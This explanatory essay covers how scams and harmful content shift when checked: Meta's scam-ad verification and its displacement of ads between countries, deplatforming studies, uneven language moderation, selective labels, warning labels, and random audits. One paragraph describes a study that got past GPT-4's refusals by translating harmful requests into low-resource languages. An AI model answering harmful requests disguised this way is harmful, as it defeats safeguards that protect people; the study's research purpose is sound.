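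In the United States, neither condition held at first. Criminals could still use the magnetic stripe or a stolen card without a PIN, and online shops were better defended than French or Australian ones had been. Fraud stayed where it was partly because criminals could still get around the chip, so the lack of movement should not be counted as its success.

The British scams are harder to judge because they require such different work. Redirecting a house deposit may take one well-timed email, whereas the average romance scam involves nearly ten payments and a long pretence of affection. A lone criminal might struggle to switch from one to the other, but an organised gang with call centres and scripts could retrain its staff.

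Banks could test this directly, because they already trace many of the accounts that scammers use to receive money. If accounts that once received redirected house deposits later received payments for fake investments, that would be good evidence that the same gangs had switched scams. If the accounts were different, that would be weaker evidence that the gangs were different, since gangs constantly replace their accounts.

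## What content moderation shows

British banks would have to trace scammers' accounts to find out whether the scammers had switched scams, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could see scams move between countries in its own records because its software moved them. The evidence about Meta comes from internal documents seen by two reporters, whose articles from November and December 2025 appear in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted view of its work.

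### Who has to prove their identity

In 2025, most advertisers on Facebook and Instagram needed only a user account, which they could open with an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. If Meta banned them, they could sign up again under another name. *Advertiser verification* makes this harder by requiring proof of identity before an ad runs.

Meta introduced the check for political ads in the United States in 2018, after foreigners had posed as American activists during the 2016 election. Rob Leathern, who oversaw the work, expected the company to extend it to other advertisers. Google began checking other advertisers in 2020 and has since verified more than 90% of all its advertisers. Meta mostly waited to extend its check until a government insisted. It also added checks on ads for particular products in particular countries. Meta's *Verification and transparency requirements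 for advertisers targeting users in India* (2025) describes the one for investment ads aimed at people in India.

Meta's staff estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. At that upper estimate, most of the cost would come from lost ad sales, some of them for scams. Unlike the companies in the earlier examples, which saved money whenever they caught an error, Meta loses a paying customer when it catches a scammer.

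Scam victims bear most of their losses themselves. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while its staff estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In another internal analysis, Meta estimated that rules in Europe and Britain that would make it liable for users' losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is close to the $9.9 billion that universal verification might have cost in total. Verification would stop only some scams, so even with that liability it might have cost Meta more than it saved, but the decision would have been much closer.

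### A budget for lost revenue

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta banned advertisers only when that probability reached 95%. It used "penalty bids" to charge other suspected fraudsters more in the auctions that decide which ads people see. If the only alternative to a ban had been to do nothing, the 95% threshold would suit a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as letting 19 scammers carry on, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. According to Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, tests of the penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Meta did earn more from each suspect ad that still won its auction.

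In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit is under 4% of the $3.5 billion above, and it also covered revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did restrict the team, it would have had the same effect as the shortage of reviewers in the 10,000-output example, and better scam detection would have made little difference once the team reached it.

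The rules were also more lenient for bigger customers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after catching it promoting financial fraud at least eight times, whereas some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. When the software flagged ads bought through Meta's main Chinese agencies, the ads stayed up until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. Some scams broke no rule. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples, Meta's staff found that only 23% violated the letter of its policies.

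In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut ads for scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The rebound suggests that the team had held the scammers back but they hadn't given up. Meta's staff also expected little from closing individual accounts, because the advertisers could soon switch to others that were still open.

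### Taiwan closes its door

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time. Regulators were dissatisfied with its progress and in 2024 ordered platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam ad could bring a $180,000 fine. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

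Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. Suppose one budgets $900 a day for Taiwan, Japan and Australia, and Meta's delivery system, which decides which users see the ads, initially spends $300 in each country. Taiwan then starts to require proof of identity, which the scammer doesn't provide, so the system can no longer show the ads there. It still has a budget of $900, so it spends $450 each in Japan and Australia. The scammer doesn't have to do anything and may not notice the change. Taiwanese users are better off, Japanese and Australian users see 50% more of these ads, and Meta earns the same amount.

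Meta saw this pattern in its experiments. In March 2025 staff wrote that revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan had moved to the other countries the advertisers were targeting, and added, "This would go for harm as well." They concluded that unless Meta verified advertisers everywhere, it would be moving scams more than fighting them. They also warned that regulators in the countries that got the extra ads would probably crack down too.

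This was easier than any switch available to card fraudsters, who at least have to find another shop. Calling it displacement stretches the term, since the scammers did not decide to move. But the result for users is the same, and a platform that watched only for changes in scammers' behaviour would miss it.

The documents leave the amount uncertain, and Reuters reports only that Meta recouped "much" of the lost revenue. An ad aimed only at Taiwan can't be shown in another country, and one that features a Taiwanese celebrity may fool few people in Australia. The delivery system had presumably chosen the original mix of users because they were the best value, so the redirected money probably leads to slightly fewer victims.

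One of the reporters, Jeff Horwitz, saw the new border from the advertiser's side. In November 2025 Horwitz bought ads promising an absurd return of 10% a week, to test whether Meta would stop them. The system refused to show them in Taiwan or Singapore, which had a similar law. They ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil instead, and reached more than 20,000 people. (Horwitz told those who replied that the offer was a journalist's test.)

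### 29% or 96%?

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that ads for investment scams had fallen by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, also says impersonation ads fell by more than 94% within 12 months of the law taking effect.

These numbers can all be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of one check on scam ads in general. The ministry counted two kinds of scam ad, the ones it had worked hardest to stop, after a year of several measures. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the law also requires platforms to remove a fraudulent ad within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities, draw up fraud prevention plans and publish reports. The ministry scans Meta's platforms with its own AI system, and the public can report suspicious ads on a website.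 More than a million reports have led to the removal of more than 500,000 scam ads and messages, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*. If verification removed 29% of investment scam ads, the other measures would have had to remove about 95% of the rest.

Figures on victims fell by less. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) reports that investment fraud cases fell from 186 a day to 90 over a few months, while other scams fell from 314 to 250. KOCPC (2026), a technology blog, cites police statistics that compare July 2026 with August 2024.

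| What fell in Taiwan | Measured over | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads, from verification alone (also in Singapore) | Immediate effect | Up to 29% |
| Investment scam ads, from all measures | About a year | 96% |
| Impersonation scam ads, from all measures | About a year | 94% |
| Reported fraud cases | August 2024 to July 2026 | 43% |
| Money lost to fraud | August 2024 to July 2026 | 71% |

The last two rows include frauds that never involved an ad, so they should fall by less even if no scammers switched methods. Some may have switched. Yang (2025), in *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*, reports a warning that scammers were turning to private messages, posing as the victim's acquaintances. (The number in that headline should be 7.8 million.) But if most of them had found equally effective methods, total losses would not have fallen so far. This is a rough comparison of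 two single months, and the police and banks were also doing more against fraud.

Scammers were still trying to run ads on Meta's platforms in Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) says Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, 3.1 million of them in 2026. Removals averaged about 350,000 a month before 2026 and nearly 480,000 a month since. The rise may only reflect better detection by Meta, but nothing in the figures suggests that scammers had lost interest in Taiwan.

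### Cleaning up the search results

In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would be next to demand verification. Japanese officials were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up, both from the library and from Facebook and Instagram.

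Eventually they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not make verification compulsory. Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, India and Brazil, with lists of words that regulators there might search for. Staff said the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

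Stone said this wasn't misleading, because the deleted ads were gone from the platforms too, and fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. The deleted ads were indeed gone, and the searches did protect some users. But a fall in the library indicates a similar fall on the platforms only if the ads that officials search for are typical. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the officials' keywords find 500 of them. If Meta deletes 475 of those, the officials see a fall of 95%, while the real fall is less than 5%.

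The same doubt applies to any government that measures scams by searching for them, perhaps including Taiwan's. But the articles contain no sign that Meta cleaned up search results there, and doing so could not have caused the drop in money lost.

### Verifying 90% of the money

Meta has since moved much closer to universal verification. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% by the end of 2025. In March, Meta (2026) promised to raise that share to 90% by the end of 2026. It said the remaining 10% would come from "low-risk businesses, like your local ice cream shop". When asked why it didn't aim for 100%, Meta called its approach "multi-layered" and "risk-based", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

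This is the rationing rule again, and leaving ice cream shops alone is sensible if Meta can recognise them. But a share of revenue can hide a great many advertisers, because most of them spend little. In November 2026 Meta's policy director for Türkiye said that half of its advertisers had been verified, Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reported. Scammers are often among the small and new ones. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. (Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some of them on their first day.)

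The unverified ten percent of Meta's revenue would have been about $16 billion in 2024, which is what the company once projected it would earn that year from scams and banned goods. Meta now calls that projection rough and far too inclusive. Still, the unverified share could include all of that projected revenue, so a lot depends on how Meta decides that an advertiser is low-risk and how hard it is for a scammer to pass as a low-risk business, such as an ice cream shop.

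Verified advertisers can be dishonest too. Consultants hired by Meta found that fraudulent advertisers in China used AI to forge documents and rented accounts from approved agencies. In 2024, about half of the advertising from newly verified Chinese agencies broke Meta's rules. An identity check shows who is paying for an ad, much as Confirmation of Payee shows whose account will receive a transfer. The main value of checking advertisers' identities may be to make it harder for banned advertisers to come back.

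Meta's best evidence that its overall approach works is a fall in users' reports of scam ads. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes a statement from Stone that these reports fell by "well over 50%" in 15 months. Meta also removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Reports are a useful signal, but they depend on people's willingness to file them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which would discourage many people from reporting.

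On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by doing too little about scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta can still contest the finding, and "firmly" rejected it, according to the Associated Press report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

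The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. The estimated cost of universal verification is coincidentally the same. If Meta responded by verifying advertisers only in Europe, its delivery system might send some of the blocked ads to countries with weaker rules, as it did when Taiwan acted.

### When a community loses its home

An ad budget moves to the next country automatically, but members of a banned online group have to decide whether to follow it elsewhere, and many don't. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) studied two groups that left Reddit, a large discussion site, for their own websites: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men bitter about their lack of sexual relationships.

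The researchers compared each group's activity before and after the move, and followed individual users whose names matched on both sites. Both groups had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than on Reddit. But the Trump supporters' posts showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation, such as hostile language and a fixation on opponents. The researchers found no comparable change among the incels.

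Following the same people helps rule out the possibility that the group looked more extreme only because its moderates had left. Outside events could still explain the change, since the Trump group moved in early 2020, just before the pandemic and in an election year, when many people's language became angrier.

A smaller, angrier group may still produce less abuse. Suppose a group writes 1,000 posts a day and 10% are hateful, which makes 100 hateful posts. If moving to a dedicated website halves the group's activity and raises the hateful share to 15%, there are 75. The share would have to double to bring the total back to 100. Those posts would also reach fewer outsiders, because people rarely come across a dedicated website by accident. But fewer hateful posts may not mean less violence, which may depend on a few members who become more radical because nobody around them disagrees any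 more.

The closure of Parler, a small social network popular on the American right, had a different result. Parler went offline in January 2021, when technology companies stopped supporting it after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) used panels that recorded people's browsing. On a given day, Parler's active users became 10.9 percentage points more likely to visit other fringe networks on computers and 15.9 points more likely on phones. Their total activity on fringe networks did not fall.

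The available substitutes probably explain the difference. Parler's users could open Gab or Rumble, existing sites that offered much the same thing. Reddit users who moved had to leave a site with millions of other users and thousands of other subjects for a new one with a single topic.

Famous people seem to lose much of their audience when platforms remove them. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) examined 165 removals of 101 influencers, using Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure interest in each person wherever they now post. A year later, searches were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and page views 43% lower. These figures measure attention rather than harm, and the fans who remain may be the most committed, but such a fall would be unlikely if most of the audience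 had followed them elsewhere.

Twitter's removal of Trump and about 70,000 other accounts in January 2021 is harder to interpret. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) found that less misinformation circulated on the site afterwards, including among people who had followed the removed accounts. The researchers could not separate the effect of the removals from that of the Capitol attack days earlier. Their data covered only Twitter, so they also couldn't measure how much of the material appeared elsewhere.

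Organised groups are better than individual fans at keeping a presence on several platforms. In the 2025 book *Safe Havens for Hate*, Tamar Mitts uses data on more than a hundred militant and hate organisations, including Islamic State and the Proud Boys. Mitts argues that differences between platforms' rules give such groups safe havens, where they can organise and recruit after stricter platforms remove them. Similar rules everywhere would leave them fewer places to go. Meta's staff saw the same remedy for scam ads, but applying it to speech carries a risk that applying it to fraud does not. If every platform applies the same wrong rule, people with a legitimate opinion have nowhere to express it.

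### Posts that few moderators can read

Platforms also check some languages far more than others. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms disclose how many moderators work in each EU language. In its first report, in 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one for Dutch. German has only about four times as many native speakers in Europe as Dutch. Staffing may have changed since, and software does much of the moderation, but one person can review only a small share of what is posted in Dutch.

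The campaign group Avaaz measured some of the consequences in 2020. It collected about a hundred false or misleading Facebook posts about the coronavirus, all of which fact checkers had already debunked. Facebook had put no warning label on 29% of the English posts, 68% of the Italian and 70% of the Spanish. The sample was small, and Avaaz was campaigning for stricter moderation. But the fact checkers had already done the laborious part of the check, so a lack of evidence about the claims can't explain the gap.

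The most serious case is Myanmar. In early 2015, Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts, Reuters reported in 2018. United Nations investigators later criticised Facebook's role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the army drove out of the country in 2017.

People who posted hatred in Burmese did so because their audience read Burmese, and they would have used it however strictly Facebook moderated English. None of this harm was displaced by stricter moderation elsewhere. It already existed in places where the platforms spent less on moderation.

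AI could make it easier for abusers to switch languages, because they no longer need to know a language to write in it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. By trying several of these languages, they got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the study doesn't show whether abusers switch languages in practice. A platform could investigate this by checking whether accounts whose posts are removed in one language start posting similar material in another.

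## Why unchecked channels look safer than they are

A platform with far more moderators for German than for Dutch, as X had in 2023, will probably find many more bad posts in German, even if its Dutch users behave just as badly. If its managers use those findings to judge where the trouble is, they will hire another German speaker. People who see warnings on some posts may also wrongly assume that somebody has approved the rest.

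### Faults turn up where people look

*Selective labels* are data in which the truth is known only for cases that an earlier decision made observable, such as the items somebody chose to check. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with introducing the problem to machine learning in 2017. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. A court finds out whether a released defendant turns up for trial, but never learns whether a detained defendant would have.

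Software trained on such records can make dangerous recommendations. Suppose judges release young defendants with several earlier arrests only when a relative comes to court and promises to look after them. Most of those released then turn up for trial. If the records don't mention relatives, the software will learn that young defendants with several arrests usually turn up, and it will recommend releasing even those who have nobody to look after them.

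A company that checks AI outputs can fool itself in a similar way. Say it makes 1,000 checks a month on two products. In both, 2% of outputs contain an error, and a check catches 80% of errors. The company arbitrarily gives 600 checks to the first product and 400 to the second, so it finds about ten errors in the first and six in the second. A risk score trained on those counts will be higher for the first product. If the company then divides its checks in proportion to the errors found, the first product will get about 600 again, and each month's results will seem to confirm the score. If it moves every check to the first product, it will find no more errors in the second.

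Dividing the errors by the number of checks solves the first version of this problem, since both products show 1.6 errors per 100 checks. But a product that gets no checks has no error rate to calculate. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. These corrections commonly give extra weight to the few sampled members of an under-sampled group, which doesn't help if the sample contains none.

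Selective labels also make a check look better than it is. The cheap filter in the earlier example catches 80% of errors, but reviewers read only the outputs it stops. Every error they confirm is therefore one the filter caught, so the company's records show a detection rate of 100%. The 38 errors it misses are among roughly 8,900 unread outputs, and a reviewer who read 100 of those at random would have about a 65% chance of finding no errors.

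Medical researchers call this *verification bias* and have studied it since at least 1983. It arises when they judge a test's accuracy only on the patients whom doctors sent for a definitive examination. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the problem outside courts and hospitals, in child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

### How warnings can make other headlines more believable

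*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment from the summer of 2017 in which 5,271 Americans saw 24 news headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. For the other participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently introduced.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised that of untagged headlines by 0.011. The increase for untagged headlines, called the *implied truth effect*, was about the same for true and false headlines. Both effects were tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. But when the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified the headline.

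A second experiment put a more noticeable red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. All 1,568 participants said they sometimes shared political content. Those shown the stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the control group.

The stamps still did more good than harm, since willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8% to about 21% overall. But if both effects stayed the same size, stamps would do net harm whenever they covered less than about 32% of false headlines. The break-even point in the first experiment was about 26%. Fact-checkers on a large platform may well cover a smaller share than either.

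However, the implied truth effect should shrink as coverage falls, at least among readers who know how many headlines are checked. Suppose half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers mark every false one they examine. If they examine 75% of headlines, an unmarked headline has an 80% chance of being true, so readers are right to trust it more. If they examine 5%, the chance is only 51%. The researchers told participants in the second experiment that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Facebook's users had no such figure and may overestimate how much is checked.

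Marking the items that pass removes the ambiguity. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly. Octopus Energy's Magic Ink likewise marked both what it had verified and what it hadn't.

### Do AI labels have the same effect?

A missing AI label could mislead people by making an AI-made image look like a photograph or a false claim look true.

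*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested the first possibility in April 2025. The researchers showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events pictured had really happened. For two-thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images carried a label. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in an image by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label lowered it by about as much. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% CI 0.014 to 0.100).

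Much of that rise may have been harmless. Trust in real photographs rose by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, while trust in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which is not statistically significant. If the extra trust goes mainly to real photographs, labels are doing some good there too, but the experiment was too small to show whether it does.

A label lowered belief by about 0.09 on the same scale, so if the 0.011 is accurate, labels would reduce belief in AI images overall as long as they covered more than about 11% of them. Platforms labelled 30% of AI-made posts in Indicator's 2025 test, so incomplete labelling is probably better than none.

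In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-made images. Some participants saw no labels, some saw a label on every AI image, and some saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

Participants who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. But they were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score for this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where zero means pure guessing. For someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false", that is roughly a fall from 59% to 58% correct. The drop was only just statistically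 significant (*p* = 0.046). Even so, about three-quarters of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

Even accurate labels can mislead people about unlabeled posts. When a platform labels AI images, someone who shares a real photograph of an old riot with a false date may gain credibility, because the photograph correctly has no label.

Other experiments disagree about how common the effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Its two experiments had 11,044 participants, far more than either of these studies. *It Works When It Works*, from December 2025, found almost no overall change in how people judged unlabelled AI-made political images. It attributes this to two effects that cancelled out. Labels implied that other images were authentic but also made people more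 suspicious of images in general.

For text, the main result is that labelling some AI-written headlines did not significantly raise the credibility of the rest. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this on 1,976 Americans in their first experiment, where one condition labelled only half of the AI-written headlines. A "false" label lowered ratings by 9.3 percentage points, but the AI label lowered them by only 2.7, and a spillover a third as large as that would be hard to detect. The data also date from 2023, when people had less experience of AI-written text.

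### What 200 random checks buy

A *random check* is a check on an item chosen by chance rather than for its apparent risk. Random checks are the most direct remedy for selective labels because every part of a channel gets some checks, regardless of its risk score.

The company with 10,000 outputs a day leaves 9,500 unflagged and unchecked. Suppose it starts checking 200 of these at random each day, at a cost of 2,000 dollars. At the usual error rate of 2%, the checks catch an average of 200 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 3.2 errors and prevent 640 dollars of loss. Judged only by the errors they catch, the checks cost 1,360 dollars a day more than they save.

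The checks also show whether the error rate has changed. If it rises to 6.25%, they catch ten errors a day on average. The company could investigate whenever it catches eight or more in a day, which would happen on nearly four days out of five at the new rate. At the old rate, it would happen by chance on about 2% of days, or roughly once in two months. Over a week, the company would expect about 70 catches at the new rate and 22 at the old one, so it could hardly confuse the two.

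At the higher error rate, the unflagged outputs cost the company an extra $80,750 a day. If random checks reveal the problem one day sooner, and the company can fix it immediately by going back to an older model, the money saved covers about two months of checking.

The sample has to be random. An employee who picks emails "at random" may well choose short ones, so software should choose them instead. The company also needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss. It can find out by adding outputs with known errors to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

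### When random checks deter

Random checks can also discourage people from cheating. The earlier formula for an attacker's payoff shows how many checks this takes. With *G* for the gain, *r* for coverage, *d* for the detection rate and a penalty *F* for getting caught, and leaving out the cost of the attempt, it becomes

(1 − *r* × *d*) × *G* − *r* × *d* × *F*

Cheating stops paying when this falls to zero, which happens when

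*r* = *G* / ((*G* + *F*) × *d*)

In words, the necessary rate of random checks is the gain, divided by the gain plus the penalty times the detection rate.

If the gain is 200 dollars, the penalty is 2,250 dollars and checks detect 80% of offences, the company has to check about 10% of items to deter them. Its 200 daily checks cover 2.1% of unflagged outputs. Checking 2.1% is enough to deter people who would lose at least 11,700 dollars if caught. That group probably includes most employees who would lose their jobs.

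With no penalty, the formula gives a checking rate of 1 / 0.8, or 125%, which is impossible. Even if the company checked everything, one attempt in five would succeed, and the offender would lose nothing on the other four. Someone who can open a new account in a minute is in roughly this position, as banned advertisers on Facebook were. Random checks can still detect and remove such people's work, but won't deter them unless they lose something significant with each attempt.

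Verifying identities therefore makes random checks more effective, because a person who can't easily come back under a new name has something to lose. Keeping records also helps. At the company's current rate, an offender has about a 1.7% chance of being caught on each attempt, but an 82% chance of being caught at least once in 100 attempts. If the company then reviews everything from that account and recovers the money, the penalty grows with every earlier success.

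The formula assumes that offenders know the rate of checks and care only about their average gain. People who dislike risk will stop at a lower rate, but those who have never heard of the checks won't react to them, which is a reason to publicise them.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims operational audits at tax returns that look suspicious. For its research audits, it groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each group. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, put the number of research audits at about 15,000 a year and falling.

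The research audits help the IRS avoid the loop that selective labels create. The IRS uses them, and not the results of operational audits, to train the risk score that helps select returns for operational audits. A group of taxpayers who look harmless will therefore still appear in next year's data.

The IRS also uses the research audits to estimate part of the *tax gap*, the difference between the taxes people owe and what they pay on time. The gap averaged 496 billion dollars a year from 2014 to 2016, or 15% of the tax owed, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. GAO explains that even these thorough audits miss some evasion, so the IRS makes a large statistical adjustment for what examiners failed to find.

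Random audits bring in much less money than targeted ones, so Henderson and colleagues looked for ways to combine them. They treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated an IRS that could audit only 600 returns a year. After two years of random selection, they used each strategy to choose audits and estimate the average misreporting in the whole population.

| Strategy | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between repeated runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
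|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit the highest predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest risk, with 10% random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Making one audit in ten random lowered revenue by about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the average error by more than half. (Purely targeted audits probably did better here than they would in practice, because the simulation began with two years of random data.)

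Adaptive bin sampling, the researchers' own method, gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit but leaves every return some chance. It corrects for the unequal chances by giving more weight to audited returns that were less likely to be selected, so a return with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Over many repetitions the errors cancel out, which is why the average error is so small. But a single estimate can be far off if it includes a return that had a very low chance of selection and so counts as hundreds.

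Henderson and colleagues prefer this method because public agencies often need estimates with a guarantee against systematic error. A company that wants one usable number might choose differently. The typical miss, which combines the average error with the spread, is about 10% for the strategy with one random audit in ten, 15% for random audits alone, 19% for purely targeted audits and 31% for the version of adaptive bin sampling in the table. For a more cautious version, it was about 25%.

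Any sampling method that gives items unequal chances of selection depends on a good record of those chances. In 2024 GAO criticised the IRS for piloting an AI method of choosing its sample without documenting the method's key components.

Random audits are also an obvious target for cuts when money is short. CFO Brew reports that the IRS lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026, and that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% in a year. An agency under that pressure may be tempted to drop random audits and keep the ones that raise the most money, even though it uses the random audits to learn where to find that money.

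### Estimating how much bad content people see

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube use random checks to estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They sample views rather than posts, because a scam that a million people see matters more than one that nobody sees. Reviewers then judge the content behind each sampled view.

A random sample of views gives a much better measure of abuse than the number of posts a platform removes, which can rise because there is more abuse or because moderators are finding more of it. It is also harder to manipulate than a search. Meta's clean-up of the ads that Japanese officials searched for would have made little difference to a random sample of all ad views.

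Measuring how common rare content is requires large samples. If reviewers find 10 views of bad content in a sample of 10,000, the estimate is 0.1%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A platform can narrow the range by sampling more heavily where its software predicts more bad content and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, much as Henderson and colleagues do with tax returns.

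A worldwide average can also hide bad content in a neglected language. Suppose a language accounts for 1% of views, and 3% of its views go to bad content. Those bad views add only 0.03 percentage points to the platform's overall prevalence. A sample of 10,000 views would contain about 100 in that language, and about three of those would be bad. The platform needs a separate sample for each language, and reviewers who can read it.

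Prevalence also depends on the platform's own rules. Reviewers who judged a random sample by Meta's policies would have missed most of the scams that Singapore's police reported, because those scams didn't break the policies. Outside researchers could apply a broader definition if platforms gave them access to a random sample.

### What random checks cost and what they miss

The usual objection is cost. The 200 daily checks in the example cost 40% as much as checking all 500 flagged outputs and prevent less than 1% as much loss. AI could lower that cost. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to minimize the cost of deciding between two possible error rates, such as 2% and 6.25%. An AI judge rates some of the items, people check the ones where a human verdict would add the most information, and the test stops once the evidence is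 strong enough. In simulations, this cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. To use the method, a company needs a set of items that both people and the AI have judged, which shows what kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

Random checks also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In the tax simulation, 53% of random audits found less than $200 of underpaid tax, compared with 37% of purely targeted ones. An honest taxpayer may spend days finding receipts, and some research suggests an audit that finds nothing can make people less compliant. The burden is much lighter for AI outputs. A company can read a random sample of AI-written emails after sending them, which delays nobody and still reveals the error rate, although it then has to write to any customer who got a wrong answer.

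More seriously, random checks are unlikely to catch rare disasters. Suppose one unflagged output in a million causes a loss of 5 million dollars. With 9,500 such outputs a day, this happens about once every 105 days and costs an average of 47,500 dollars a day, more than all the ordinary errors in the unflagged outputs combined. The random checks have a 1.7% chance of catching each one. On average, the company would wait about 17 years for its first catch and suffer nearly 60 of these losses in that time.

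A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If the company makes 73,000 random checks in a year and finds nothing that would lead to a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as one in 19,000, about 50 times the rate in this example. Some dangerous work also looks ordinary to the person checking it, as the malicious changes to xz Utils did.

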